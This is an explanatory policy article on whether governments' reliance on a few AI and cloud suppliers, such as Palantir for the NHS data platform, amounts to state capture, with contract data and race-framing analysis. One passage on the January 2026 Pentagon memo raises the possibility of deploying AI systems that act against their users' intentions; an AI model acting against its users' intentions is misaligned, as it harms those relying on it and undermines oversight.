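# Government dependence on a few technology firms for AI, and whether it amounts to state capture

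## What state capture means and how governments buy AI

State capture occurs when private interests shape a state's rules and decisions for their own benefit. Economists at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development developed the idea around 2000 to explain what had gone wrong in parts of the former Soviet bloc. Critics now apply it to the technology companies that sell governments cloud computing, data platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). Governments buy most of their advanced AI from a few of these companies, often in a hurry because officials believe they are in a race. Whether this amounts to capture depends partly on how the term is defined and partly on what happens in actual purchases.

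### One purchase, from need to renewal

The National Health Service (NHS) in England keeps its data in many places and formats. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, gives the example of a hospital scheduling an operation, where staff may have to open several IT systems to learn what the patient needs and which theatre is free. The Federated Data Platform is software that sits on top of those systems, and its stated purpose is to give staff a single view of them. Palantir, the American data analytics firm that supplies it, was working for the NHS well before the platform went out to tender.

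In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Palantir offered NHS policymakers its Foundry software for £1. A contract for about £1 million followed in July and a two-year, £23 million deal in December, according to the trade publication Digital Health. In June 2023, months before the main award, NHS England (the body that runs the service) gave Palantir a further contract, worth £24.9 million, to move its existing projects to the new platform. HSJ, a journal for health managers, reported that NHS England bought through an official framework rather than an open tender. Rivals complained that Palantir had an unfair advantage.

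The main contract did go to open tender. Assessors judged the bids on financial stability, commercial compliance, technical capability, information governance, data security and social value, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. A consortium led by Palantir, with Accenture and PwC among its members, won in November 2023, beating bidders that included Oracle and IBM. Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023) put the value at £330 million over seven years, with at least £25.6 million in the first. The £330 million is a maximum, and NHS England committed to only three years, from March 2024, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more.

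Security was a criterion in the tender and then became a set of continuing conditions. All data must stay in the UK. Palantir may process it only as an NHS user directs, and may not train an AI model on it. In an extreme event, the NHS can take control of the service. (The US government handles this stage separately, through an authorization programme for cloud products called FedRAMP.) In deployment, each hospital trust or regional board that joins gets its own version of the platform, and NHS England runs a national one. The NHS owns what it commissioned, including the model that defines how the data fits together, while Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry. If the NHS left Palantir, it would therefore keep its data and data model but need another platform to run them on.

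The contract's three committed years end in March 2027, and NHS England had to give notice by December 2026 to end it then. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) urged ministers to use this break clause and either build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier. On 16 November the health minister James Frith announced a two-year extension instead. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that the NHS will open a tender for the next contract in the second half of 2027, and that the tender will take 18 months. Frith told MPs that "we must avoid over-dependence". Writing for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) objected in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have told Palantir that day that its contract was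 ending.

An 18-month tender that opens in July 2027 would finish around January 2029, two months before the extension runs out. One that opens in October would finish after the extension ends. To have a successor under contract by March 2027, ministers would have had to start a tender in about September 2025. By the time MPs were debating the break clause, it was too late for an open competition on that timetable to produce a replacement, whatever rights the contract gave the NHS.

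### The four supply layers

Governments get AI systems through four layers of suppliers. The lowest layer is chips. Nvidia sells most of the important AI chips, and governments usually pay for them indirectly, through whoever runs the data centre. The next layer is cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out processing power and storage. The four companies share a US Department of Defense contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028.

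AI models form the layer above the cloud. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the best-known frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The top layer consists of applications and integration services, which connect a model or an analytics tool to an agency's own records and routines. Palantir and consultancies such as Accenture sell at this layer. The NHS platform also belongs here. It is data software rather than a language model, but a model would be connected to patient records at this layer.

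The layers are hard to separate. Google sells cloud computing and models, and it designs chips. Späth and Molinero Junior (2025) argue in *Infrastructural Capture*, a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, that an agency's model is not interchangeable with others because it comes tied to one provider's cloud, data architecture and tools. If so, an agency that wants to change its model may have to change its cloud too.

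### What counts as capture

The strictest definition comes from a 2000 World Bank working paper by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, *Seize the state, seize the day*, which separates three practices that others had grouped together as corruption. State capture is when firms shape the rules by making private payments to officials and politicians. Influence is when they shape the rules without such payments. Administrative corruption is petty bribery over how officials apply existing rules. A software company that bribes a minister to write a procurement law around its product has engaged in state capture. If it gets the same law because the ministry relies on the company, that is influence. Bribing a clerk to overlook a missed deadline would be administrative corruption.

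The evidence came from a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries, which asked managers whether private payments to institutions such as parliaments, courts and central banks had directly affected their business. In the countries with the most capture, firms that practised it grew more than twice as fast as other firms, but the enterprise sector as a whole grew less than half as fast as in low-capture countries. In *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann later recounted these results to South Africa's judicial inquiry into state capture. Another finding was that influence tended to belong to large incumbents with formal ties to the state, while newcomers used capture to compete with them. By that distinction, a big cloud company that never pays a bribe may be exercising influence rather than capture.

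Regulatory capture is an older and narrower idea, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to regulate. Economists trace it to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which Stigler proposed that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Industries want subsidies, barriers against new rivals, rules that hinder substitutes, and price-fixing.

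Stigler's best example is state weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, limits were looser where rail hauls were longer and trucks threatened the railways less. Stigler could make his case without evidence of bribery because the details of the rules closely matched the railways' interests. The idea only partly applies to AI, since a government that buys software is first a customer. It applies when the same government also writes the rules for its suppliers.

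Later definitions of state capture do not require a bribe. *State Capture Analysis*, a World Bank discussion paper (Fiebelkorn 2019), uses the Bank's 2017 definition, under which private actors capture a state when they use control over resources, threats of violence or other influence to bend policy or its implementation to a narrow interest. Because this definition covers applying rules as well as making them, it includes corrupt procurement, such as officials using single-source contracts to steer work to politically connected firms. Hellman and Kaufmann moved in the same direction when they told the South African inquiry that capture can often be legal, because the elite that benefits also decides what the law allows. But their submission still defines capture by "illicit private gains", which is in some tension with the claim that it can be legal.

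Späth and Molinero Junior define state capture as "the movement of decision-making power into private control", whether through regulation, agenda-setting, control of information or institutional leverage. They cite Hellman and colleagues for this, which is odd because under that 2000 paper's definitions, everything on the list would count as influence unless money changed hands. But they draw a useful distinction between privatization, which moves a state function into private hands, and capture, which moves the power to decide. Privatization can make capture easier without amounting to it.

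Baykurt (2024), in *Corporate Capture*, drops even that distinction and counts privatization as a strategy of capture alongside lobbying and public relations. Used this broadly, "capture" covers nearly any close dealing between a state and a technology company and is no longer much of an accusation. Another variant, "vendor capture", describes governments that have lost the expertise to judge their suppliers.

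The broad sense of state capture, in which private interests shape public decisions to their benefit by any means, fits the dispute over AI suppliers. The strict sense would leave little to discuss. Powell's objections to the NHS contract range from unfair procurement to public trust, but they do not include bribery.

### The privatization-dependency loop

Späth and Molinero Junior also propose a mechanism they call the privatization-dependency loop. A public agency hands a complex job to a company with better technology. The agency then comes to depend on the company, meaning it cannot replace the company within a time and at a cost it can bear. This dependence gives the company the leverage to change the agency's decisions. The company uses that leverage to win a larger role in the next round of outsourcing, and the cycle repeats.

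The step from outsourcing to dependence has the best evidence. NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, and Elon Musk's company SpaceX is now its main means of getting astronauts and supplies to the International Space Station. For cloud computing, Späth and Molinero Junior cite a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that restrictive licences had left six federal agencies with higher costs and fewer choices. That is good evidence of switching costs (everything a buyer must spend or lose to change supplier), but it does not show that the agencies could not leave. For AI itself, the case is mostly argument. Späth and Molinero Junior suggest that agencies absorb a model's categories until alternatives become hard to imagine, but they offer no example of an agency that tried to change models and failed.

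Späth and Molinero Junior give one vivid example of leverage. During a quarrel over a budget bill in 2025, President Donald Trump threatened to withdraw billions of dollars in public funding from Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to decommission the Dragon capsule that carries NASA's crews. The supplier clearly had the means to hurt the government, but leverage is the power to change decisions, and Späth and Molinero Junior name no decision that changed. Trump's threat also came first, which suggests that each side had power over the other.

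The last step, from leverage to more outsourcing, would make this a loop, but it has the weakest support. SpaceX's revenue from Pentagon contracts rose from about $200 million in 2022 to a projected $3 billion in 2025, which "coincides neatly" with Musk's growing political clout. The rise may reflect that clout, but by the same account SpaceX had cut launch costs elevenfold compared with the Shuttle, and a supplier that much cheaper would win more work without any leverage. The analysis also contains a counterexample, in which the Pentagon bought more from SpaceX in order to depend on it less, by commissioning a military satellite network that the Pentagon will own and control itself. Späth and Molinero Junior mostly present capture as a future risk, though in places they write as if the loop had already closed.

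Sinha (2025), in *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, argues that vendors now set the agenda for procurement, a less visible way they might win the next contract. In accountable procurement, officials consult the public, define a problem and study ways of solving it before they write the vendor's scope of work. Sinha argues that a government that starts by deciding to buy AI has skipped the early steps. The NHS purchase fits this a little, because Foundry arrived in 2020, before the tender for a permanent platform. But the NHS did not need a vendor to discover that hospital systems do not exchange data.

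### A three-part test

A charge of capture, then, rests on several claims that need separate evidence:

1. Is there dependence? Could the government replace the supplier within a time and at a cost it can bear?
2. Does that dependence give the supplier leverage over what the government decides?
3. Have public decisions in fact shifted to the supplier's benefit, compared with what officials would otherwise have done?

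The first two questions come from the loop. The third comes from Stigler and from Hellman and colleagues, who looked for capture in the rules and in who gained from them. Answering yes to all three would establish capture in the broad sense. Capture in the strict sense would also require proof of illicit payment. Fiebelkorn sets a comparable standard for statistical work, which must combine evidence of political connections with evidence of how firms receive favours and how much better the connected firms then perform. Connections alone prove little, since South Korea in the 1960s had close ties between politicians and business without the stagnation that such ties brought elsewhere.

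The evidence from the NHS contract is mixed. On dependence, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee holds that Palantir is not the only company able to supply such software, and NHS England says it can export its data at any time. Yet a new tender takes 18 months before any migration can start. On leverage, no public account describes Palantir threatening to withhold anything or extracting a concession. The extension benefits Palantir, which called it good news, but the same announcement opened a competition that Palantir could lose (Frith did not say whether it may bid). The government's own project assessors had also given the programme a green rating in July 2025, and ministers might have extended any supplier's contract with that record.

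Market share doesn't answer any of the three questions, though critics of technology companies often cite it. By one 2024 estimate, Amazon had about 32% of cloud sales, Microsoft 23% and Google 11%. An agency with portable software might leave the largest seller without much trouble, while another whose records are in a small firm's proprietary format cannot move at all. Sometimes the obstacle lies outside the buyer. When the UK Ministry of Defence signed a £240.6 million agreement with Palantir in December 2025, its notice referred to the Palantir systems of NATO and other allied nations. A large share doesn't prove leverage either, since a company with a lot of government business has a lot to lose in a quarrel. And companies can win most of a market by being cheaper or better, as SpaceX did in launches, without any official having bent a decision in their favor.

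## How concentrated government spending on AI is

Buying from many firms makes a government somewhat less dependent on any one of them, because it has other suppliers to turn to. But these firms are hard to count because governments rarely keep separate accounts for AI. In March 2026, when a parliamentary question asked for the total value of British government AI contracts since July 2024, the minister Ian Murray pointed to the public contract databases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Researchers therefore do their own counting, usually by searching contract descriptions for words such as "artificial intelligence".

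### US federal contracts

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, provides the main count for the United States. It uses a database of federal contracts kept by the firm Leadership Connect and counts those whose descriptions include "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The contracts are split into three batches. The batch labelled 2022 runs from October 2016 to January 2022, the 2024 batch from then to September 2023, and the 2026 batch, with 1,743 contracts, from then to March 2026. For each batch, the study gives obligated funds, the money agencies have committed to pay, and potential value, the most the contracts could reach if agencies used every option.

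| Batch label | Obligated funds | Potential value | Obligated as share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

A follow-up article, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), gives the 2024 figure for obligated funds as $355 million, which looks like a mistake. Both articles put the growth to $7.2 billion at 966%, which fits a base of $675 million; growth from $355 million would be over 1,900%. The May study lists $355 million as the potential value for 2022, so the figure was probably copied from the wrong cell. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026), on IBM's website, again gives $675 million.

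The contract counts in the 2024 row are also inconsistent. The second batch contains 489 contracts, yet the study lists 657 for the Pentagon alone in 2024. This is possible only if the 2024 totals also include the 472 contracts of the first batch. (The June article gives 961 contracts for 2024, the sum of the two.) If so, agencies committed about $414 million in the 20 months of the second batch, or $21 million a month. In the 30 months of the third, they committed at least $6.5 billion, or about $217 million a month, which is still a tenfold rise.

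The Pentagon accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of federal AI contracts ($90.7 billion of $91.8 billion), but 76% of the number of contracts. People quote the 98.9% figure, and Denford and colleagues call it a share of federal AI "spend", but it is a share of what agencies might eventually spend. The Department of Health and Human Services has the second most contracts, with 134, and NASA is third with 71, but the combined potential value of their contracts is only $183 million.

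Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the large firms that now dominate contract value. All five work mainly in the top supply layer, applications and integration. None is a major cloud provider or a developer of frontier models, so a list of the leading federal AI vendors leaves out most of the AI companies people worry about depending on. A keyword search of contracts will miss a cloud service or model that an agency gets as part of another company's product.

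At the other end, 87% of vendors have only one or two contracts. Denford and colleagues take this as a sign that the market is healthy and still evolving. (Amazon is a donor to Brookings, though the study includes a disclaimer of any influence.) The 87% figure shows that small firms can enter the market. It is weaker evidence that an agency could replace a large supplier, because a firm that has run one pilot project may not be able to replace the company that integrates an agency's data.

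### What a ceiling measures

Most of the potential value is in contracts under which an agency and a supplier agree on terms first, and the agency then prices each order as it comes. The ceiling limits the total value of the orders, but the agency does not have to spend that much.

How concentrated government AI spending looks can depend on whether it is measured by the potential value of contracts or by obligated funds, the money agencies have committed. Suppose one company signs an agreement with a $10 billion ceiling and receives a first order of $10 million, while a hundred other firms win fixed contracts of $5 million each. That company has 95% of the market by potential value but only 2% by obligated funds. A second such agreement the following year would nearly double the market's potential value while barely increasing obligated funds. Something similar has happened to the federal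 totals. As large agreements came in, obligated funds fell from 74% of potential value to 8%, which means agencies have not yet committed about 92% of the $91.8 billion total.

Contract ceilings shared by several companies can distort the total further. The four cloud companies share a Pentagon contract worth up to $9 billion. A database that listed the full ceiling for each company would count $36 billion. Denford and colleagues don't say how they handled such cases.

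When an agreement with a single supplier has room left under its spending ceiling, an agency can usually place a new order without running a new tender. The ceiling therefore shows how much business the supplier could receive before it next has to compete, which matters for dependence even if the money is never spent.

### The Microsoft figure in Britain

Microsoft has reportedly held over £1 billion in UK public-sector AI contracts since 2018, nearly three times Palantir's total. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and Kukadia, 2026), an interview study of AI in British public services, cites Tussell, a company that sells data on government contracts, for this figure. The comparison was right in November 2025, when Sky News published *Revealed* (Coates, 2025) using Tussell's data. Microsoft then had a little over £1 billion in contracts, and Palantir had 25 contracts worth £376 million.

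Tussell's earlier count is now out of date. Piggott's *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (2026), the November 2026 update, lists £1.03 billion for Microsoft and £670 million for Palantir, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The Ministry of Defence's £240.6 million agreement with Palantir in December 2025 probably explains most of the change.

Nearly all of Microsoft's total comes from a single purchase. In 2021 the Met Office, the national weather service, hired the company to provide a supercomputer for weather and climate forecasting over ten years. *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (Horton, 2025) puts that contract at £1.03 billion, which equals Microsoft's total to the nearest £10 million. At the time, it made up just under a third of all the AI contract value Tussell had found. Microsoft's total is therefore weak evidence of how many departments rely on its AI.

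Tussell finds its contracts by searching titles and descriptions for AI-related capabilities, products and company names, and it admits that deciding what counts as AI is "highly subjective". The results are broad enough that its ten largest AI suppliers include Hochtief, a German construction group, with £300 million, and Init, which sells technology for public transport, with £259 million. Tussell lists the NHS data platform at £182 million rather than the £330 million maximum, perhaps because it leaves out the optional years.

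The same search also misses a lot of spending. Asked in July 2025 what the government had paid Microsoft for digital services over the latest twelve months, the minister Georgia Gould said that the Cabinet Office held no full figure, but gave about £1.9 billion for one purchasing arrangement with the company, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025). That arrangement is worth more than all of Microsoft's AI-tagged contracts since 2018. A department that wanted to leave Microsoft would also have to replace its ordinary office software and cloud services, which a search for AI contracts would mostly miss.

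The British public sector awarded 2,224 AI contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and October 2026. US-based suppliers won £2.28 billion of this and UK-based suppliers just under £2.2 billion. AI is a small part of public technology spending. In 2025, when the total was £3.45 billion, Horton reported that AI made up roughly 2.5% of the value of public contracts for IT services and software.

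### Systems instead of contracts

The Canadian government published a register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Government organisations had built 43.3% of the systems and outside vendors had built 38.1%, while 6.1% were open-source developments. Microsoft was the vendor for 46 systems, more than any other company.

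The 43.3% of systems built in-house are evidence that governments can still build AI, and some organisations, including National Defence, listed only in-house systems. But Microsoft's 46 systems make up about 30% of those built by vendors, and Das and colleagues see a concentrated reliance on a few foreign technology providers. Both readings are fair, and the register isn't enough to decide between them because it counts systems, not spending or importance. A chatbot that answers questions about farm programmes and the software that helps the border agency flag high-risk travellers each count as one system.

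"In-house" also has a narrow meaning here. A department counts as the developer even if its programmers built a chatbot around a rented language model. According to Das and colleagues, the register contains little information about infrastructure, so the share of in-house systems that run on a rented model or a commercial cloud could be small or nearly all of them. The register also covers only 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations, and 44% of the systems in it were still in development.

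### The concentration index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with ten suppliers scores 8,290 if one has 91% and the other nine have 1% each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

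Piggott's figures, which include the Met Office supercomputer, give the British AI contract market a Herfindahl-Hirschman index between 730 and 800, depending on how suppliers outside the top ten split the remainder. A market divided equally among about 13 suppliers would have a similar score. By the usual standard, this market is not concentrated.

The index measures only one supply layer at a time. Suppose a government buys ten applications of equal value from ten different companies. The application layer scores 1,000. If six of the applications run on one cloud and four on another, the cloud layer scores 60² + 40², or 5,200, which is equivalent to fewer than two equal suppliers. A list of the government's contracts would show ten company names and might not mention either cloud. If the larger cloud failed or raised its prices, six of the ten applications would be affected.

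This could have happened in Britain in the 2021–22 financial year, when the government spent more than £2.8 billion through G-Cloud, its purchasing framework for cloud services. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Amazon was well ahead of every other supplier with £147.8 million, but that was only about 5% of the total. Deloitte, PA Consulting, BAE Systems and Capgemini came next, and such firms often build on other companies' clouds. Any money they passed on to Amazon would count as their sales, not Amazon's.

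The worldwide cloud market is moderately concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that a year later Amazon had lost three points and Google had gained three, which implies about 26% and 16%. His *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (2026) put Microsoft at 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The squares of these three shares, a rough measure of concentration, add up to roughly 1,300, a little less than the year before, because Amazon's lead has shrunk. Anthropic, which most governments know as a seller of models, has also entered the top ten cloud companies.

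These shares cover all customers, so they are weak evidence of how concentrated any one government's spending is. An agency that uses a single cloud provider for everything has a cloud index of 10,000, however the world market is divided.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to look below the top layer. The researchers started from 36 model developers, collected over 13,000 public documents and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. Converted to the 10,000-point scale, the index for ties between companies is 540 for chips and computing, 360 for models and 260 for data. As the two-cloud example would suggest, concentration is highest in the hardware that everything else runs on.

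The scores are too low to take literally because Cen and colleagues count relationships and ignore their size, so a multibillion-dollar chip order counts the same as a start-up's trial account. They expect shares of revenue to show more concentration. Their map also places US federal agencies and the US military among the organisations furthest downstream, meaning they mostly receive AI from others and supply little. That position is normal for a customer and doesn't show whether the customer could change suppliers.

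### Buying without competition

Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) identified 7,294 companies that each received at least 90% of their unclassified Army, Navy or Air Force money without competition in fiscal 2025. Payments committed to these companies rose 57% to $97 billion, nearly a quarter of the three services' contract total. Bloomberg Government links the increase to the Pentagon's push for faster buying.

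This figure covers everything the three services buy, including spare parts, although it is cited in arguments about AI. The $97 billion in one year is more than 13 times the $7.2 billion that Denford and colleagues found for AI across the whole government over two and a half years. The figure also doesn't show that a few firms have taken over, since it involves 7,294 companies. Still, uncompeted contracts are more relevant to dependence than market share is, because a common reason for skipping competition is that only one firm can do the work.

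Denford and colleagues found that open competition was by far the most common way of awarding AI contracts, though a "significant number" were awarded without competition. They suppose that agencies made these awards because they thought only one firm had the capabilities they needed. The agencies may have been right, but an agency can also believe a product is unique because it has never looked for another.

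### Finding capture in contract networks

*From corruption to state capture* (Fazekas and Tóth, 2016) presents a method that might show capture, which market shares can't. It distinguishes capture from widespread corruption by the pattern of suspicious contracts. If they are scattered at random across a government, officials here and there are breaking the rules, but if the same buyers and suppliers keep making them with one another, a group may have taken over part of the state.

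They tested this on Hungarian public contracts from 2009 to 2012. They first gave every contract a corruption risk score between 0 and 1, based on warning signs such as a single bidder, an unpublished call for tenders or unusually long eligibility criteria. They kept a sign only if it was associated with less competition in the data. For example, giving bidders five days or fewer raised the probability of a single bid by 21.2% compared with giving them more than 20 days.

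Next they draw a network linking public buyers to their suppliers, and give each link the average risk score of the contracts between the two. They then sort the organisations by how high and how varied their scores are. An organisation whose contracts are nearly all high-risk counts as fully captured, while one with high but uneven scores counts as partially captured. About 60% of Hungarian buyers and suppliers combined fell into one of these two groups.

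In the last step, Fazekas and Tóth look for communities, meaning sets of organisations that deal with each other more than chance would predict. Some communities form for innocent reasons, such as local councils tending to hire local builders, so they focus on those made up mostly of captured organisations. In 2009–10, 32% of organisations belonged to a community where more than two-thirds of the members were captured. After Viktor Orbán's party won the 2010 election and centralised the government, high-risk organisations moved closer to the centre of the network relative to the others.

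The method detects restricted competition, which is only a proxy for corruption. Companies with direct political connections did have higher risk scores, but only by 0.011 on the 0-to-1 scale. Fazekas and Tóth admit that more sophisticated corruption could escape detection altogether. They also leave open who is capturing whom. Their account of Hungary after 2010 is mainly about politicians steering contracts to associates, whereas the usual charge against AI suppliers is that the companies are capturing the government.

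*Corruption Risk in Contracting Markets* (2019) later extended the network approach to more than four million contracts in the European Union, using a simpler warning sign, the absence of competition. Nobody appears to have published a study applying either method to AI contracts. Cen and colleagues come closest, since they also search for communities and find one that groups US federal agencies with Anthropic, Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. But they have no risk scores, so their results show who deals with whom, not whether anyone acted improperly.

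The Hungarian method would need some adaptation for AI. Fazekas and Tóth drop organisations with fewer than three contracts in a period, because their behaviour is too erratic to reveal a pattern. In the Brookings data, that would remove most of the 87% of vendors with only one or two contracts. They also restrict the scores to markets with at least three different winners, so that a single bid is likely to be informative. For a frontier model or a specialised data platform, a single bid may only mean that one company had a suitable product. Their method also links buyers only to direct contractors, so a cloud company that supplies ten contractors would not appear.

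For the NHS data platform, the framework purchase from Palantir in June 2023 would raise the risk score, and the openly tendered main award that November would lower it. Even if both scored badly, that would not amount to capture of the wider state under Fazekas and Tóth's definition, which requires the same pattern to recur across a group of public bodies and suppliers that deal mainly with each other.

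## How race urgency narrows what governments buy

Race framing presents AI as a contest between states or firms in which delay means defeat. Officials who think a rival is about to pull ahead shorten the bidding for contracts. Fazekas and Tóth counted a very short bidding window as a warning sign of corruption, but honest officials do this too. Race framing could therefore leave a government with a few large suppliers even if nobody in the government wants to favour them.

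In rough outline, leaders would announce a race and set a deadline. To meet it, officials would shorten the competition, the testing or both, then turn to firms that already hold security approvals and can supply a whole department, because a newcomer would need months to reach that point. There is some evidence for one of these steps, since very short bidding windows made single bids more likely in the Hungarian data. Those were ordinary public contracts, though, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement for AI.

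### The Pentagon memo of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Pentagon leaders a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The department issued three coordinated memos that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He also told officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

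Hegseth did not define "alignment." In AI research, the word means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend for it, so he may have been accepting systems that sometimes act against their users' intentions. Inside a bureaucracy, it could also mean agreement among offices, in which case he was accepting purchases that some offices oppose. Either way, he ranked the two risks without giving evidence about the size of either.

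Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's AI work, to agree with vendors on a schedule for putting the latest models into use within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. For comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its Top Secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Seven flagship projects also had six months to give their first demonstrations. Hegseth wanted one of them, GenAI.mil, to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models at every classification level.

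Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including contracting, certification, test and evaluation, and authorization to operate, which is the security approval a system needs before it can run on a government network. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

To score well on the 30-day criterion, a company needs a steady supply of new models, hosting and approvals at each classification level, and staff who can repeat the integration work after every release. OpenAI or Google can do this, but a university laboratory with an excellent model for interpreting sonar probably can't. A sonar model may not need a new version every few months anyway. Hegseth did tell officials to accept security approvals that other parts of the Pentagon have already granted, which helps firms of any size, but only if they already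 have an approval.

The 30-day period also starts when a company releases a model, regardless of what adversaries do. Although Hegseth wrote of a race against other militaries, suppliers determine how often the Pentagon has to meet this criterion. If OpenAI releases three models in a year, the Pentagon has three deadlines.

### The action plans and the July 2025 awards

The memo built on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which opens by describing a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. The White House argued that the main bottleneck was slow adoption in large organisations rather than a shortage of models. It wanted agencies to give frontier language models, as far as practicable, to all employees whose work could benefit. It also wanted the Pentagon to try to switch workflows permanently to AI as quickly as practicable once they had been automated.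 Suppliers would be harder to leave if nobody kept up the old way of working.

Yet the same plan contains several ways of keeping options open. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, was to run a procurement "toolbox" that let agencies choose among multiple models. The White House also backed open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because they free startups from dependence on a closed provider. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. The White House called for research on the problem, but six months later Hegseth, working from the same plan, told the Pentagon to accept the risk.

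On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to help develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out tasks of several steps. CDAO used its own acquisition authority and presented the awards as proof that the Pentagon could buy at the speed of the technology. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, April 2026), a report from Congress's auditor, identifies the awards as other transaction agreements, which mostly fall outside federal procurement rules. GAO had earlier found that such agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency.

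This looks like the end of the process, with a short list of large firms and a fast award. But the Pentagon had not rushed into generative AI. Its Task Force Lima spent almost 18 months on studies before the department endorsed the technology, as the trade publication Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The awards also went to four competitors instead of one, and they came six months before Hegseth's 30-day criterion, which therefore can't explain them. (The Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic over usage terms.)

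Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (DSIT, 2025) came first. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which published it in January 2025. To Clifford, the risks of investing and preparing too little seemed much greater than the risks of doing too much, and he called this an "asymmetric bet". In the UK Government's response to the plan, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, added that "this race is speeding up and we must continue to move fast". Clifford, like Hegseth, thought slowness was the bigger danger. But Clifford was willing to risk mainly wasted money, while Hegseth was willing to accept faulty systems or overruled offices.

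Clifford's proposals for procurement also differ from the Pentagon's. Under his "Scan > Pilot > Scale" approach, a department would buy a small pilot quickly, test it, publish the results and expand it only if it worked. Controls would increase with the size of the investment, so departments would move fastest when a mistake would waste little money. Clifford wanted the government to pay startups for each competition round they got through, design national tenders for new entrants, and include contract clauses requiring suppliers to keep assessing newer technologies. He also wanted Britain to be the best state partner for companies building frontier AI, which may be hard to reconcile with being a demanding customer.

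DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reported that the department had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions and had sped up procurement. The department aimed to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. That is a different race from the American one, because a country can adopt AI faster than France or Japan by buying everything from American suppliers, and that might even be easier.

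These documents rely heavily on the metaphor of a race. Officials who waive a test because of a race "for the foreseeable future" have no obvious date for bringing the test back. The space race had a finish line, the Moon landing, after which NASA could in principle go back to slower methods. Being in a race also doesn't show how urgent any particular purchase is. Hegseth wrote that the US military already had a lead. The White House told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing American adoption with that of rivals. Those comparisons would justify a deadline better than the metaphor does, though they would need to measure what AI achieves as well as how many people use it.

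### Large models as the default

Haste can also narrow the kind of product a government considers. An official with little time has good reason to choose the dominant type of AI, currently large general-purpose models, because they can attempt hundreds of tasks immediately and a single contract can cover a department. A small specialised model needs suitable data and its own tests, and a publicly built system needs staff to build it. Reform without AI may require a change in the law, and it doesn't help meet a target for the number of AI users.

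A benefits office might have a backlog because applicants must send in the same document three times. A chatbot could help staff chase the missing copies. Asking for the document only once would remove that work, but an agency that began by deciding to buy AI may never consider this. Sinha made the same complaint about vendors setting the agenda, but a government can also narrow its own options this way.

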